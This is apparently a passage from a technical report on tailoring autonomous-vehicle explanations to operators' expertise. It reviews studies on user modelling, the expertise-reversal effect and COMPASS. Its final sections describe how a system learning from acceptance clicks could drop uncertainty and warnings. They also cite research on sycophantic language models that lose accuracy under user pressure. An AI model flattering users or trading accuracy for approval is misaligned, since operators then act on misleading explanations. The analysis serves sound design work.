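Knowledge of the mission is the easiest of the four to track, because the dialogue state already records what the interface has reported. It also changes fastest, and it doesn't pass automatically to the next operator at a shift change, so the system should keep a separate user model for each person rather than for each workstation.

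### Five ways to build a user model

| Source of the estimate | Cost to the operator | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned role | None | Treats everyone with the same job title alike |
| Self-report | A few seconds for each subject | People misjudge their knowledge, and ratings go out of date |
| Clarifying question | One interruption per question | Stretches one answer to cover other subjects |
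| Vocabulary and follow-up questions | None, but needs several turns | Mistakes copied terms for knowledge, and silence for understanding |
| Behavioural signals, such as typing | No effort, but a loss of privacy | Mistakes tiredness or an unfamiliar keyboard for ignorance |

Self-reports of expertise can be fairly accurate. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 students used a chatbot to research topics in chemistry, computer science and business, rated their own expertise and took a quiz. In every subject, those who called themselves proficient or expert averaged more than 7 points out of 9, while self-described novices averaged 5.1 to 5.8. The quiz came after the research, so it partly measured what people had just learned. Students also changed their ratings during a session, raising them as a subject became familiar and lowering them when they met an unexpected concept.

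Inferring expertise from vocabulary requires no effort from the user, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Speaking the Right Language*, Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025) used a language model to label the expertise that users showed in 25,033 conversations with Bing Copilot. It labelled 63.9% of the users novices and 1.6% experts. The assistant's replies seemed to assume more expertise than the user had shown in 57.4% of conversations, and less in 4.23%. Users whose expertise was underestimated tended to be less satisfied, mainly on complex tasks, though the correlation was weak (−0.15). These proportions of novices and experts would be a poor starting estimate for a control room, where nearly everyone has some training.

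A single question can also come from almost anyone. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) gave GPT-4o the same exam questions five times each and asked how expert the person asking was. Agreement between runs was 41 for one set of questions and 31 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. The model answered "unknown" for 28% of the first set and 83% of the second. This is a failure for personalising answers, as Cao and Huang argue, but "unknown" is a sensible reply to a question that anybody could have copied from a textbook. A builder should let the software give that answer rather than force it to guess.

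### Updating the estimate during the conversation

*Adaptive Generation in Dialogue Systems Using Dynamic User Modeling* (Janarthanam and Lemon, 2014) describes an early system that learned about its users while it talked to them. It gave spoken instructions for setting up a home broadband connection and had to decide, for each of 13 objects, whether to use the technical name or a description. A technical name such as "broadband filter" is quicker for users who know it, but others need a description such as "small white box". During the test, a hidden person turned the users' speech into formal requests so that speech-recognition errors would not affect the results.

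The user model had one entry for each technical name, initially set to unknown. When the system used a name, the entry became false if the user asked what it meant and true if the user responded appropriately.

The harder part was deciding when to risk a technical name. Janarthanam and Lemon recorded 12 conversations with systems that used either only names or only descriptions, and tested what 17 people knew. They used these data to build simulated users, and the system practised on them in about 5,000 conversations. It learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score. The score, called adaptation accuracy, was the share of references that suited what the user knew at the start, averaged over the objects.

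The system learned to use technical names early to test whether the user knew them, and then to stop testing and adapt. It also learned which names users tend to know together. When a user asked what an Ethernet cable was, the system described the Ethernet light and socket without first trying their names.

Janarthanam and Lemon then compared it with a simple rule on 36 real users. The rule used each technical name at first and switched to a description only if the user had queried that name.

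| Measure | Simple rule (17 people) | Learned method (19 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptation accuracy | 63.91% | 84.72% |
| Time taken | 7.86 minutes | 6.98 minutes |
| Task completed correctly | 84.7% | 99.47% |
| Overall satisfaction, from 1 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.35 (difference not significant) |

The simple rule is a weak baseline because it cannot predict anything about a name it has not yet used. In simulation, a hand-written method that narrowed the user down to one of five known profiles did about as well as the learned method (77.5% against 80.0%, not significantly different), so a team that knows its operators well may not need reinforcement learning.

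In this work, "expert" only means someone who can pick out the object when they hear its name. Janarthanam and Lemon note that such a person may not understand what the object does. Similarly, an operator may know the term "GPS fix" but not why the vehicle needs one.

Probing is also riskier in some situations than in others. A probe that puzzles a broadband customer wastes a few seconds, but an operator may lose time during a fault. An interface can put its probes in routine status messages and use plain descriptions in urgent ones.

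### One question, worked through

True, false and unknown are coarse values. A system can instead store a probability and update it with Bayes' rule, which weights the earlier probability of each possibility by how well that possibility explains the new evidence. *Towards Probabilistic Planning of Explanations for Robot Navigation* (2024) represents a robot's estimates of its user this way, but it estimates the user's preferences, such as for short or long explanations, rather than the user's knowledge.

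Suppose the team's records suggest that 40% of the people who use the interface are experts on this vehicle and 60% are novices. An operator asks, "Has auv1 finished its GPS fix?" Assume that 60% of experts would use the term "GPS fix" in such a question, and 15% of novices. Then

P(expert | term) = (0.4 × 0.6) ÷ (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.15) = 0.24 ÷ 0.33 ≈ 0.73

One question has raised the estimate from 40% to 73%. But if the interface had used the words "GPS fix" in its previous message, novices would be far more likely to repeat them. If their probability of using the term were 50% instead of 15%, the estimate would be 0.24 ÷ 0.54, or 44%, barely above the original 40%. The software therefore has to check who used the term first.

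Those likelihoods are invented, but Janarthanam and Lemon used their recorded conversations to estimate likelihoods for what happens after the system uses a technical name. They called a name "hard" if it led to more requests for clarification than average, and "easy" otherwise. The table applies their figures to the same starting estimate of 40%, assuming that experts know the name and novices do not.

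| After the interface uses a term | Chance if the operator knows it | Chance if not | New estimate that they know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard term, and the operator asks what it means | 5.8% | 84.5% | 4% |
| Hard term, and the operator does not ask | 94.2% | 15.5% | 80% |
| Easy term, and the operator does not ask | 98.0% | 85.0% | 43% |

An operator's request for a definition is strong evidence that they don't know the term. Silence is much weaker evidence that they do, especially for an easy term, because people who don't know such a term rarely ask about it. Janarthanam and Lemon found that some users who did not understand a name did the wrong thing instead of asking. Their figures come from a handful of conversations about cables, so a builder should replace them with counts from real operators.

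The software should count each term only once as evidence of what the operator knows. If it treated five uses of "GPS fix" as five separate pieces of evidence, the estimate in the first example would rise above 99%, although the operator had shown familiarity with only one term. A question about a GPS fix should also change only the estimate of the operator's knowledge of this vehicle, not of AI methods.

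### Two methods from 2026

The most detailed recent tests of expertise estimation used general assistants. Neither of the two studies described here included people who supervise autonomous systems.

#### Reading the question and the typing

ExPerT estimates the user's expertise separately for every question. While a student types, the software records how long they hold each key, the time between keys, the number of corrections and the typing speed, and summarises these for each word. GPT-4.1 then receives the question, the typing summary and ten of the student's other questions with the student's own ratings, and chooses one of five levels from novice to expert.

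Park and colleagues collected 1,270 questions and compared the predictions with the students' ratings. An average error of 1 means that a prediction typically differed from the student's rating by one level.

| What the model received | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|
| The question, with age, field of study and other personal details | 1.25 |
| Typing summary and ten rated examples | 0.79 |
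| Question text and ten rated examples | 0.49 |
| Question text, typing summary and ten rated examples | 0.40 |

Park and colleagues report that ExPerT's error was 65.7% lower than that of the strongest earlier method, which scored 1.16. But that method is a weak baseline, because students rated themselves novices on 651 of the 1,270 questions, and software that always answered "novice" would have had an error of about 0.95. ExPerT's error was 18% lower than that of the version that used text and rated examples but no typing data, which is a fairer comparison.

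The method seems to depend a good deal on whose rated examples it uses. Its predictions became worse when Park and colleagues took the examples from other students, partly because people type so differently. An operator would therefore have to rate themselves repeatedly before the method worked at its best, even though it is meant to avoid self-reports.

ExPerT was also weakest at recognising experts. Its F1 score, which combines the share of cases a method finds with how often its label is right, was 0.86 for novices and 0.43 for experts, where 1 is perfect. The expert score is uncertain because only 45 questions came from self-described experts, but the weakness could matter in a control room, where most operators may be experts.

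In a follow-up, 16 of the students rated their satisfaction with answers to their earlier questions. Answers adapted to ExPerT's estimate averaged 3.98 out of 5, close to the 4.01 for answers adapted to the student's own rating and above the 3.59 for unadapted answers. These ratings don't directly measure how well the students understood the answers.

#### Asking the user

Cao and Huang built an assistant called PASSING that asks people about their expertise before it answers, averaging about 1.2 questions per conversation. Software first maps the concepts a person needs to follow the answer. The assistant then chooses what to ask and how to phrase it, and records what the reply reveals, such as which facts the person knows and whether they reason from rules or from experience.

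The assistant learned its questioning strategies by practising on simulated users with different levels of knowledge. Some of these users refused to answer badly phrased or demanding questions, so the assistant learned to favour questions that people would tolerate.

Cao and Huang tested it on new simulated users and on ten graduate students. Each student held 50 conversations, playing people at five levels of expertise. The table gives the share of conversations in which the assistant identified the right level.

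| Who answered | Language model | Multi-subject exam questions | School science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | GPT-4o | 77.1% | 87.4% |
| Simulated users | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 77.1% | 78.9% |
| Students playing a role | GPT-4o | 68.7% | 76.7% |
| Students playing a role | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 67.3% | 56.0% |

Methods that asked no questions scored between 16% and 22%, about the same as picking one of five levels at random. The researchers took the opening questions from exams and assigned the levels separately, so the wording gave no clue to the asker's level and these methods had little chance of doing better. The result supports asking when the opening question gives no such clue, but it does not show how much asking would add to a longer conversation.

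The human test was also easier than real use. Each student received a description of their assigned level, sample replies and a list of the concepts that someone at that level would know. The assistant looked for much the same features as those in the descriptions. A real operator has no such guide, and may not know which parts of the vehicle's behaviour they have misunderstood.

Even 1.2 questions per request would soon annoy an operator who is watching several vehicles. A control-room version could ask its questions before launch and store the answers. "Have you supervised this type of vehicle on a survey before?" is a better question than "Are you an expert?", because the operator can answer it with a fact and it concerns only one of the four subjects. During the mission, the system could ask again only when the answer would change the explanation and the operator has time to reply.

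### How estimates go wrong

An operator's job title is a reasonable first guess at what they know, but the system shouldn't rely on it for long. A "senior pilot" may have years of experience with one vehicle and a week with another. In the ExPerT study, the version that relied on personal details such as age and field of study did worse than it would have by always answering "novice". Profiles also work poorly for types of user the designers left out. When Janarthanam and Lemon gave their hand-written method only three of the five profiles, it scored 42.8% with simulated users of one missing type, against 83.6% for the learned method. The system should therefore use a role only to set the starting probability, and a few pieces of contrary evidence should be enough to overturn it.

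An estimate of what the operator knows can become outdated because people learn during the conversation. In Janarthanam and Lemon's study, about 55% of users who didn't know a technical name learned it after hearing it once, and everyone learned a name after the system explained it. Their user model recorded only what people knew at the start, so the system could have kept describing an object after the user had learned its name. *KnowSim* (2026) tests assistants on simulated users who learn. Its novices start out unaware of 50% of the relevant ideas and know 10% well, while its advanced users know 80% well and struggle with 10%.

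An operator's knowledge can also go out of date, because people forget and vehicles change. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) gives a language model a record of what a user knows about a kitchen robot. If the robot explained something several weeks ago, the model is instructed to mention when. The study used synthetic data, so it does not show that people benefit, but storing a date with each entry is easy. For a vehicle, each entry also needs a software version. After an update that changes when the vehicle surfaces, the interface should treat even its most experienced operators as new to that behaviour.

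Using typing records to estimate what an operator knows can be intrusive, because the records can identify a person. Park and colleagues also warn that using them may disadvantage people with motor impairments or unfamiliar equipment. An employer could also read a low estimate of an operator's knowledge as a judgement of competence. Operators who suspected this might avoid asking basic questions, which would leave them less informed and the user model less accurate. A team should start with evidence from the conversation, keep any behavioural data on the operator's own computer, and let operators see and correct their entries.

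An expert at the end of a night shift may type slowly and make many corrections. Software that treats this as a lack of knowledge would add background detail, when a tired expert probably needs a shorter message. Park and colleagues use two rules to limit this error. Hesitation over technical terms can lower the estimate of the operator's knowledge only slightly, and fluent typing alone cannot raise it.

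Comparing how fast an operator types technical terms and ordinary words might help to separate the two causes, since fatigue should slow both. Summarising the typing word by word makes that comparison possible, but it reduced ExPerT's error only from 0.41 to 0.40, and Park and colleagues did not test tired users. It is safer to store knowledge and attention separately. The system can then use the time since the shift began and the number of open alarms to lower its estimate of what an operator can attend to, without changing its record of what they know.

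## Adjusting explanations for novices and experts

A system can adapt its messages to its estimate of what an operator knows. Because that estimate will sometimes be wrong, the builder has to decide which parts of a message the system may change. A misjudged operator may have to read an extra sentence or ask what a term means, but should not miss a warning.

### What can change and what cannot

Five features of an explanation can safely vary from one operator to another.

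| Feature | For someone who needs more help | For someone who needs less |
|---|---|---|
| Detail | Taking a GPS fix at the start of Survey0 to improve the survey data | GPS fix |
| Vocabulary | The vehicle's estimate of where it is | Position estimate |
| Number of supporting reasons | It is near Survey0, the survey needs an accurate position, and the rules allow surfacing | It is near Survey0 |
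| Format | Full sentences | One line in a fixed order |
| Background | GPS signals do not travel far through seawater | None |

An explanation has to give everyone the same facts, uncertainty and warnings. It can leave out a supporting reason that the operator already knows, such as the survey's need for an accurate position. But it has to include a rival reason, such as the move to safe depth, even for experts, because that reason is part of the uncertainty.

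Suppose the underwater vehicle auv1 is spiralling up, and the system has two candidate reasons with medium confidence in each. Three operators could then receive these messages:

| Operator | Message |
|---|---|
| Trainee | auv1 is climbing in a spiral, which is how it normally comes up. There are two possible reasons, with medium confidence for both. It may be going to take a GPS fix, because GPS does not work under water and Survey0 needs an accurate position. Or it may be moving to its safe depth of 5 metres. If it comes all the way to the surface, a GPS fix is more likely. The system has not checked for a buoyancy fault, which could also make it rise. Last report 10:00. |
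| Veteran pilot | auv1 climbing: GPS fix for Survey0 or safe depth (5 m), medium confidence for both. Buoyancy fault not checked. Last report 10:00. |
| Autonomy engineer | auv1 climbing: GPS fix for Survey0 (0.55) or safe depth, 5 m (0.45), medium confidence for both, likelihoods not calibrated. Source: decision tree on shore, not the vehicle's log. Buoyancy fault not checked. Last report 10:00. |

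The pilot's message is about a quarter as long as the trainee's, but it contains both candidates, the confidence in each, the unchecked fault and the time of the report. A builder can store those items as required facts and have the software reject any version that omits one. The engineer's version also gives the source of the reasons, because an engineer can follow up by requesting the vehicle's log.

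The trainee's message links what the vehicle is doing to its purpose. Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Dual Nature*, tested that combination on 104 students who had never played the board game *Quarto!*. A trained explainer told each student how the game works, what its strategy and tactics are about, or both. Students who heard both did better than the other two groups combined on questions about using what they had learned (p = 0.030), but not on factual questions. The effect was small, and a board game is very different from a control room, but trainee operators also need to use an explanation, not just remember it.

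The format of an explanation can affect how much people rely on a system, as well as how fast they read. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), 95 people judged tutors' work with help from GPT-4. Explanations in running text made people overrely on the model more, but also made them less likely to reject correct advice. Highlighting the relevant words had neither effect. Switching novices from highlights on the chart to paragraphs of reasons may therefore also change how readily they accept a wrong answer.

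### When help for novices hinders experts

The *expertise reversal effect* is the finding that teaching methods which work well for beginners can stop helping, or do harm, as people learn more. Sweller, Ayres and colleagues (2003) reviewed the early evidence for it in *The expertise reversal effect*.

The usual account starts from working memory, which can hold only a few new items at a time. According to Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, a beginner has no stored knowledge to organise those items, so a written explanation does this instead and frees capacity for learning. An expert already has the knowledge and has to match the explanation against it, which uses the same limited capacity. The matching is harder if the expert organises the subject differently from the text.

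In this theory, an expert is someone who can fluently do one particular kind of task, so even a preschool child can be an expert at folding paper. A pilot can therefore be an expert on the vehicle's manoeuvres but a beginner on its planning software, and may need opposite kinds of explanation in consecutive messages.

Kalyuga lists results as effect sizes, which express the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. In the table, a positive number means the version with more help worked better.

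| Comparison | Less knowledgeable | More knowledgeable |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagrams with or without embedded text, test of operation and troubleshooting | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| The same diagrams, test of fault-finding | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Animated engineering diagrams with or without narration | 1.18 | −0.62 |
| Definitions of hard words in the text or in a separate glossary | 0.30 | −0.53 |

In the wiring and engineering studies, the researchers followed the same trainees through several stages of intensive training and found that the text that helped them as beginners later hindered them. The groups were small, with 17 people in the first wiring comparison and 30 in the later one, so the exact sizes of the effects are uncertain. The glossary study compared fifth-grade pupils with university students, who differ in much more than vocabulary.

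A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues, described in Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, found the same pattern across 176 results from 60 studies of almost 6,000 people. People with little prior knowledge did better with high-support teaching (an effect size of 0.505), while people with a lot did better with low-support teaching (0.428).

*The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* randomly assigned 93 students to be "novices" or "experts" in statistical analysis, giving the experts a better introductory text. Added explanations showed the reversal on a test of applying the material to new problems, but not on a test of remembering it. Random assignment rules out prior differences between the groups as the cause, though the "experts" had only read a clearer introduction.

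These studies measured what people learned, usually from material they had to work through, but an operator mostly wants to know one thing about one vehicle and can skim. Kalyuga says that extra material interferes especially when knowledgeable people cannot avoid processing it, which suggests that where the background appears matters as much as whether it is included.

*I don't know anything about laptops!* (Schott, Hienert and colleagues, 2026) supports this with a study in which 251 people discussed a new laptop with a scripted shopping chatbot. One version of the chatbot gave only technical recommendations, such as 8–16 GB of RAM. Others added a label ("entry-level to mid-range"), a sentence on what RAM does, or both. Participants then rated the conversation from 1 to 5.

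| Rating | Novices, technical only | Novices, label and explanation | Experts, technical only | Experts, label and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The amount of information was appropriate | 3.10 | 3.91 | 3.26 | 3.96 |
| I learned something new | 2.86 | 3.97 | 2.87 | 3.20 |
| I can trust this chatbot | 3.38 | 3.80 | 3.29 | 3.76 |

Novices benefited from the explanations. Experts' ratings did not differ significantly between versions, though on average they rated the fuller version slightly better. Labels alone did not help novices, who found them the least appropriate of the four versions, presumably because "mid-range" is useless to someone who does not know what RAM is for.

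Schott and colleagues recommend one inclusive interface for everyone. That conclusion fits a laptop purchase better than a mission, because their experts had rated themselves 5 or higher out of 7, each explanation was a single sentence, and nobody was under time pressure. Ratings of an explanation also don't measure whether an expert took three seconds longer to find the important part, a delay that a pilot controlling six vehicles would notice.

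Both sets of results are compatible with a layout that puts the required facts first, in a fixed order, and any background after them in a separate sentence that experts can skip. Longer background can go behind a link, like the glossary that suited the university students.

The system should offer background even to expert pilots when a fault is one that no pilot has seen before, because such a fault probably makes them all beginners for a while. Kalyuga describes a study in which adding pictures to a simulation of gases helped beginners and hindered more advanced pupils, but helped both groups when the material was more complex.

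### How COMPASS chooses a style

Instead of setting the style by rule, a system can learn which style each kind of person accepts. Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Prompt*, built a prototype called COMPASS that does this for explanations of plans. Their main example is a building site where three robots and a human worker share jobs such as laying foundations and installing plumbing. A planner decides who does what, and a language model explains the plan. COMPASS writes the language model's instructions, in six steps:

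1. It identifies the reader's profile, which is AI expert, domain expert (finance or administration) or non-expert.
2. It represents the reader's attention and understanding as hidden levels, such as low, medium and high. The software cannot observe these levels, so it keeps a probability for each.
3. It takes in a prediction of each level. COMPASS expects errors in these predictions and uses a table of how often each true level occurs together with each predicted one.
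4. It considers the available settings: long or short, technical or casual, and a step-by-step list, a paragraph or bullet points.
5. It calculates the *policy*, a rule that picks the setting with the highest expected reward given those probabilities.
6. It inserts the chosen settings into a prompt, and the language model writes the explanation from the plan.

The reader then accepts or rejects the explanation, and that response changes the rewards for everyone with the same profile. The framework is a partially observable Markov decision process, which dialogue researchers have also used to decide when to ask a clarifying question.

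#### The reward for an accepted style

COMPASS calculates the reward, or utility, of a setting like this:

utility = 5 + 15 × κ × r^0.88

r = (accepted + 1) ÷ (accepted + rejected + 2)

Here r estimates the chance that a reader with this profile will accept an explanation with that setting. The added 1 and 2 stop the estimate from jumping to 0 or 1 after a single click. The factor κ (kappa) is 1 if the setting suits the reader's hidden state, 0.75 if it partly suits it and 0.5 if it does not.

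In the paper's worked scenario, AI experts at first receive long, technical explanations in paragraphs. Many more of them then respond to the paragraph format, and most reject it. With κ = 1:

| | Accepted | Rejected | r | r^0.88 | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 29 | 8 | 30 ÷ 39 = 0.77 | 0.79 | 16.9 |
| After | 34 | 57 | 35 ÷ 93 = 0.38 | 0.42 | 11.3 |

COMPASS then switches AI experts to a step-by-step list because the paragraph format's score has fallen below that of an untried format, which starts with r = 0.5 and a utility of about 13.2.

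Vázquez and colleagues point out that changing the 5 and the 15 would not change the policy. The exponent 0.88, which they take from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people value gains and losses, makes an improvement to an unpopular setting count for slightly more than the same improvement to a popular one. The penalties in κ have more influence. A setting that completely mismatches the reader's state needs an acceptance rate about 2.2 times as high as a matching one to be selected, and the paper offers no measurements to support those penalties.

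#### What a guess about attention changes

Suppose that experts accept 80% of long explanations and 60% of short ones. Suppose also that long explanations suit high attention (κ = 1) but not low attention (κ = 0.5), and that the reverse is true of short ones. These figures are invented, but the utilities follow from the formula.

| Chance that the reader's attention is low | Utility of a long answer | Utility of a short answer | Choice |
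|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16.1 | 10.7 | Long |
| 80% | 12.4 | 13.6 | Short |

COMPASS switches from the long answer to a shorter one when the chance of low attention passes about 69%. Whether one warning from the predictor is enough depends on the time of day. Suppose the predictor detects 80% of cases of low attention and raises a false alarm in 20% of other cases. At the end of a shift, when perhaps half of operators have low attention, a warning raises the chance to 80%, so COMPASS shortens the answer. In mid-morning, when perhaps one in ten does, the same warning raises it to only 31%, so COMPASS keeps the long answer.

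This handles a doubtful signal sensibly, because the system needs stronger evidence before it overrides what people usually prefer. When the AI expert in the paper's scenario returns after a long day, the system predicts a higher chance of low attention and shortens its explanation to bullet points, but keeps the vocabulary technical.

Vázquez and colleagues did not build the predictor, however. They assume one exists and cite research on estimating attention from eye movements, heart rate and how people use a system. The scenario therefore shows that the software responds to a change in its inputs, but not that anyone can supply accurate inputs in a control room.

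The scenario attributes each rejection to the format, but the reader may have disliked the length, the tone or the plan itself. Pooling feedback by profile also means that an engineer who likes paragraphs will stop receiving them because colleagues do not like them.

#### The study of 32 people

Vázquez and colleagues surveyed 15 AI experts, 4 domain experts and 13 non-experts. Each read an explanation in the style that the initial policy recommended for their profile and rated its detail, tone and format from 1 to 5. They then chose their preferred detail, tone and format, and read and rated a second explanation written to match. The table shows counts of how the ratings changed, with three ratings per person for each of two plans.

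| Profile | Building site: rose | Same | Fell | Farm: rose | Same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 21 | 14 | 10 | 24 | 10 | 11 |
| Non-experts | 16 | 10 | 13 | 17 | 15 | 7 |
| Domain experts | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

For the building site, ratings rose more often than they fell among AI experts and non-experts, but fell more often than they rose among the four domain experts. Four people are too few to generalize to finance staff. They had also given the first explanation only 4s and 5s, so their ratings had little room to rise.

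The second explanation followed each person's own choices, not a policy learned from feedback. The study therefore tests whether people like getting what they ask for, and they did only somewhat. Among non-experts, 13 of 39 ratings for the building site fell after they chose the settings themselves. People may also rate a text more favorably when they know it follows their choices.

The clearest improvement was in format for AI experts, with 9 of 15 ratings rising for the building site and 11 of 15 for the farm. The initial policy gave this group paragraphs, a choice the researchers based on their own knowledge of the field. Feedback from the readers corrected this choice immediately.

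Telling a model how much detail to give or which audience to write for also does not guarantee that the text will match. Of the 19 people who received a building-site explanation that the model had been told to write in high detail, 12 described it as a summary. In a separate test, five computer scientists tried to guess the intended audience of each of the 72 explanations. They were right 49.8% of the time for the building site and 62.4% for the farm, but recognised only 23.3% of the farm explanations for non-experts. The texts still contained terms such as "Pareto optimality", which the prompt template required every explanation to cover, so a casual tone could not make up for the technical content.

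Telling a language model to "write for a trainee" is not enough, so the vehicle's builder should also measure the finished message, for example by counting its words and checking it against a list of terms the trainee has not met.

### Does adapting to expertise help?

Professionals say they want explanations suited to their level of expertise. A healthcare worker in *From Tool to Agent* (2026) complained that current systems treat all users alike and sketched separate designs for experts and trainees. The study found that detailed explanations could slow experts down, while condensed ones left trainees without enough guidance.

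People are also more satisfied with answers that match their expertise. In their test of the typing-based method ExPerT, Park and colleagues showed students two answers to each question. Students rated the standard answer 3.71 out of 5 on average, and the one written for their self-reported level 4.36. The quizzes that followed could not show which answer taught students more, because each student had seen both.

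Siyan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, measured performance with a company's assistant for a customer-data product. They recruited 16 of the product's users, but three experts never consulted the assistant, so the analysis covers the other 13: five novices, four intermediates and four experts. Each person answered two sets of eight certification questions in ten minutes per set, using the standard assistant for one set and a version adapted to their expertise for the other. The adapted version gave novices simpler words, more detail and step-by-step directions, and gave experts short answers with more jargon.

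| Group | Score with the standard assistant | Score with the adapted assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 49.2% | 56.0% |
| Intermediates | 56.3% | 51.3% |
| Experts | 68.3% | 74.2% |
| Everyone | 58.1% | 62.0% |

The scores cover only questions on which people consulted the assistant. With at most eight questions per set, one more correct answer raises a participant's score by at least 12.5 percentage points, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

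In the workload ratings, people felt slightly less rushed with the adapted version but reported more mental effort and frustration. They also found its answers a little harder to understand (3.46 out of 5, against 3.61). Siyan and colleagues suspect that the novices' answers were too long for a timed test, and the extra processing also delayed them.

To check, they afterwards asked four of the novices to compare pairs of the same kind of answer, with only the time pressure removed. The novices now preferred the adapted answer in 78.6% of comparisons for helpfulness and 85.7% for ease of understanding.

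Designers disagree about what novices need, and time pressure may explain part of the disagreement. Siyan and colleagues use a prompt that requests more detail for novices, whereas Cao and Huang recommend short answers in plain words because beginners are easily overwhelmed. Both approaches can suit a trainee operator at different times. While the vehicle is climbing unexpectedly, the trainee needs a short, plain message that ends with what to watch for. After the vehicle has dived again, the trainee can read a more detailed explanation of why it surfaced.

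The adapted assistant also gave the answer outright less often. Of the responses that people relied on, 23.1% contained the answer directly, compared with 47.3% for the standard version. People using the adapted assistant more often worked out the answer from what they had read (34.6% against 18.2%), but they also guessed more often. Working out the answer may be good practice for a student, but a trainee on shift should get the likely reasons first and practice later.

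#### Passive adaptation and control

Adaptation is passive when the system adjusts its answers and the user has little say in how. In the exam study, the researchers set each participant's expertise level beforehand from their role and experience. If the software had inferred it from their questions, it would have misjudged the novices and given them short, jargon-filled answers. Novices tended to copy the exam's wording, despite instructions not to, so their queries averaged 20.1 words, against 10.8 for experts, and contained more jargon. A language model rated the novices' queries as the most expert of the three groups.

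Trainee operators could trigger the same mistake by pasting an alarm message into the chat, which is another reason for the software to check who used a term first.

Siyan and colleagues conclude that people need some control over the style, such as a switch for length. Each answer could have three buttons next to it, for "shorter", "more background" and "technical detail". Pressing one gives the operator that version immediately, and is better evidence of what they want than a guess from their vocabulary. The buttons should only add or remove optional parts, so that "shorter" cannot remove the warning about the unchecked fault.

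#### Being addressed as a novice

An adapted explanation shows the operator how the system has classified them. Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026), in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability*, argue that a robot's explanations should be neither overwhelming nor patronising, and that users should help decide what adapts and how. They also point out that the adaptation is usually opaque, so a person may not know that they are reading a simplified version. This is a position paper with no experiment.

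The evidence on how people react is limited but somewhat reassuring. The laptop experts did not mind a sentence explaining RAM, perhaps because the adviser gave it to everyone, so it implied nothing about them. The exam novices preferred answers written for novices when they had time to read them, and in 85.7% of comparisons said those answers suited their expertise better. Under time pressure, the non-experts had rated the standard assistant as the better match.

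Neither group consisted of professionals whose supervisors might see the setting. A pilot with 20 years' experience who receives "GPS does not work under water" may conclude that the system is badly made and pay less attention to the next message. In *Do Expressions Change Decisions?* (2025), 31 participants said that an inappropriate tone could also undermine an AI system's credibility, and others feared manipulation or confusion if the tone changed suddenly. People also disagree about friendliness. Some participants in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) felt that a warm tone encouraged them to ask questions, while another tried to make ChatGPT more direct and found that it kept validating them.

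A builder can avoid most of this by using one neutral tone for everyone and changing only the content. The interface can also show the current setting with a label that describes the message rather than the person, such as "Background: on".

### What happens when the system learns from acceptance

COMPASS rewards a style of explanation when people accept it. People can accept an explanation they don't understand, so a system that learns from acceptance could come to favor explanations that please people without helping them understand.

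There is still a good case for using clicks as feedback. People rarely fill in longer feedback forms, and a click takes almost no effort. Clicks can also correct designers' mistakes, as they would have done for the AI experts who disliked paragraphs. And COMPASS can choose only the detail, tone and format, so if every available version is true and complete, learning from clicks can only pick the most popular of several honest messages.

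That argument depends on every version being complete. Suppose a builder treats the rival reason as optional detail, so the system can choose between these two answers to the question about the spiral:

| Answer | Accepted | Rejected | Utility (κ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| auv1 is taking a GPS fix. | 95 | 5 | 19.2 |
| auv1 may be taking a GPS fix or moving to its safe depth. The system has not checked for a buoyancy fault. | 80 | 20 | 17.2 |

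The counts are invented but plausible. The first answer is clear and definite, and on most missions it is correct. Operators press "accept" when they read the message, several minutes before the vehicle's next report can show whether it was right. The system would therefore learn to leave out the uncertainty, and the harm would appear only on a mission where the vehicle is rising because of a fault.

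Research on sycophancy, a language model's tendency to agree with and flatter its users, shows how far approval can diverge from accuracy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one to be mildly agreeable and one to be strongly agreeable, while the standard version got no added instructions. In the first test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version was right 81.9% of the time, the standard one 59.6% and the strongly agreeable one 8.7%.

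They then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions, and had 198 others get feedback on emails from one. People rated the accurate version as significantly less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the standard one. A system that learned from those ratings would have become less like the accurate version, which best resisted pressure.

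The result is somewhat less discouraging than it sounds. The agreeable versions did not score significantly higher than the standard one. People rated conversations about opinions and drafts, while the accuracy figures came from a separate set of factual questions. The instruction to point out flaws may also have made the accurate version sound cold, and a builder could perhaps make it warmer without losing the accuracy. An operator whose vehicle is at risk may value a correction more than someone chatting about working hours would.

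Novices are likely to suffer most if a system learns to please its operators. Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, followed 20 professionals and found that experts more often reviewed the AI's work critically, while novices more often copied it or checked it only superficially. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, one participant who relied heavily on AI for studying assumed that the chatbot would correct any mistake, but an agreeable chatbot will often fail to do so. A veteran pilot who accepts the explanation "auv1 is taking a GPS fix" may still notice that the climb is too fast, while a trainee may have only the explanation to go on. The trainee's click would also count as much as the veteran's in the totals that shape the next trainee's message.

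Designers who want a system to learn from feedback can reduce these risks in two ways. They can fix the required facts before learning starts, so that clicks affect only the optional parts of an explanation. They can also have the system hold each "accept" until later reports from the vehicle show what it was doing, then discard the clicks on explanations that turned out to be wrong. Neither measure detects true explanations that operators often accept but misunderstand.

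## Testing whether the explanations help operators

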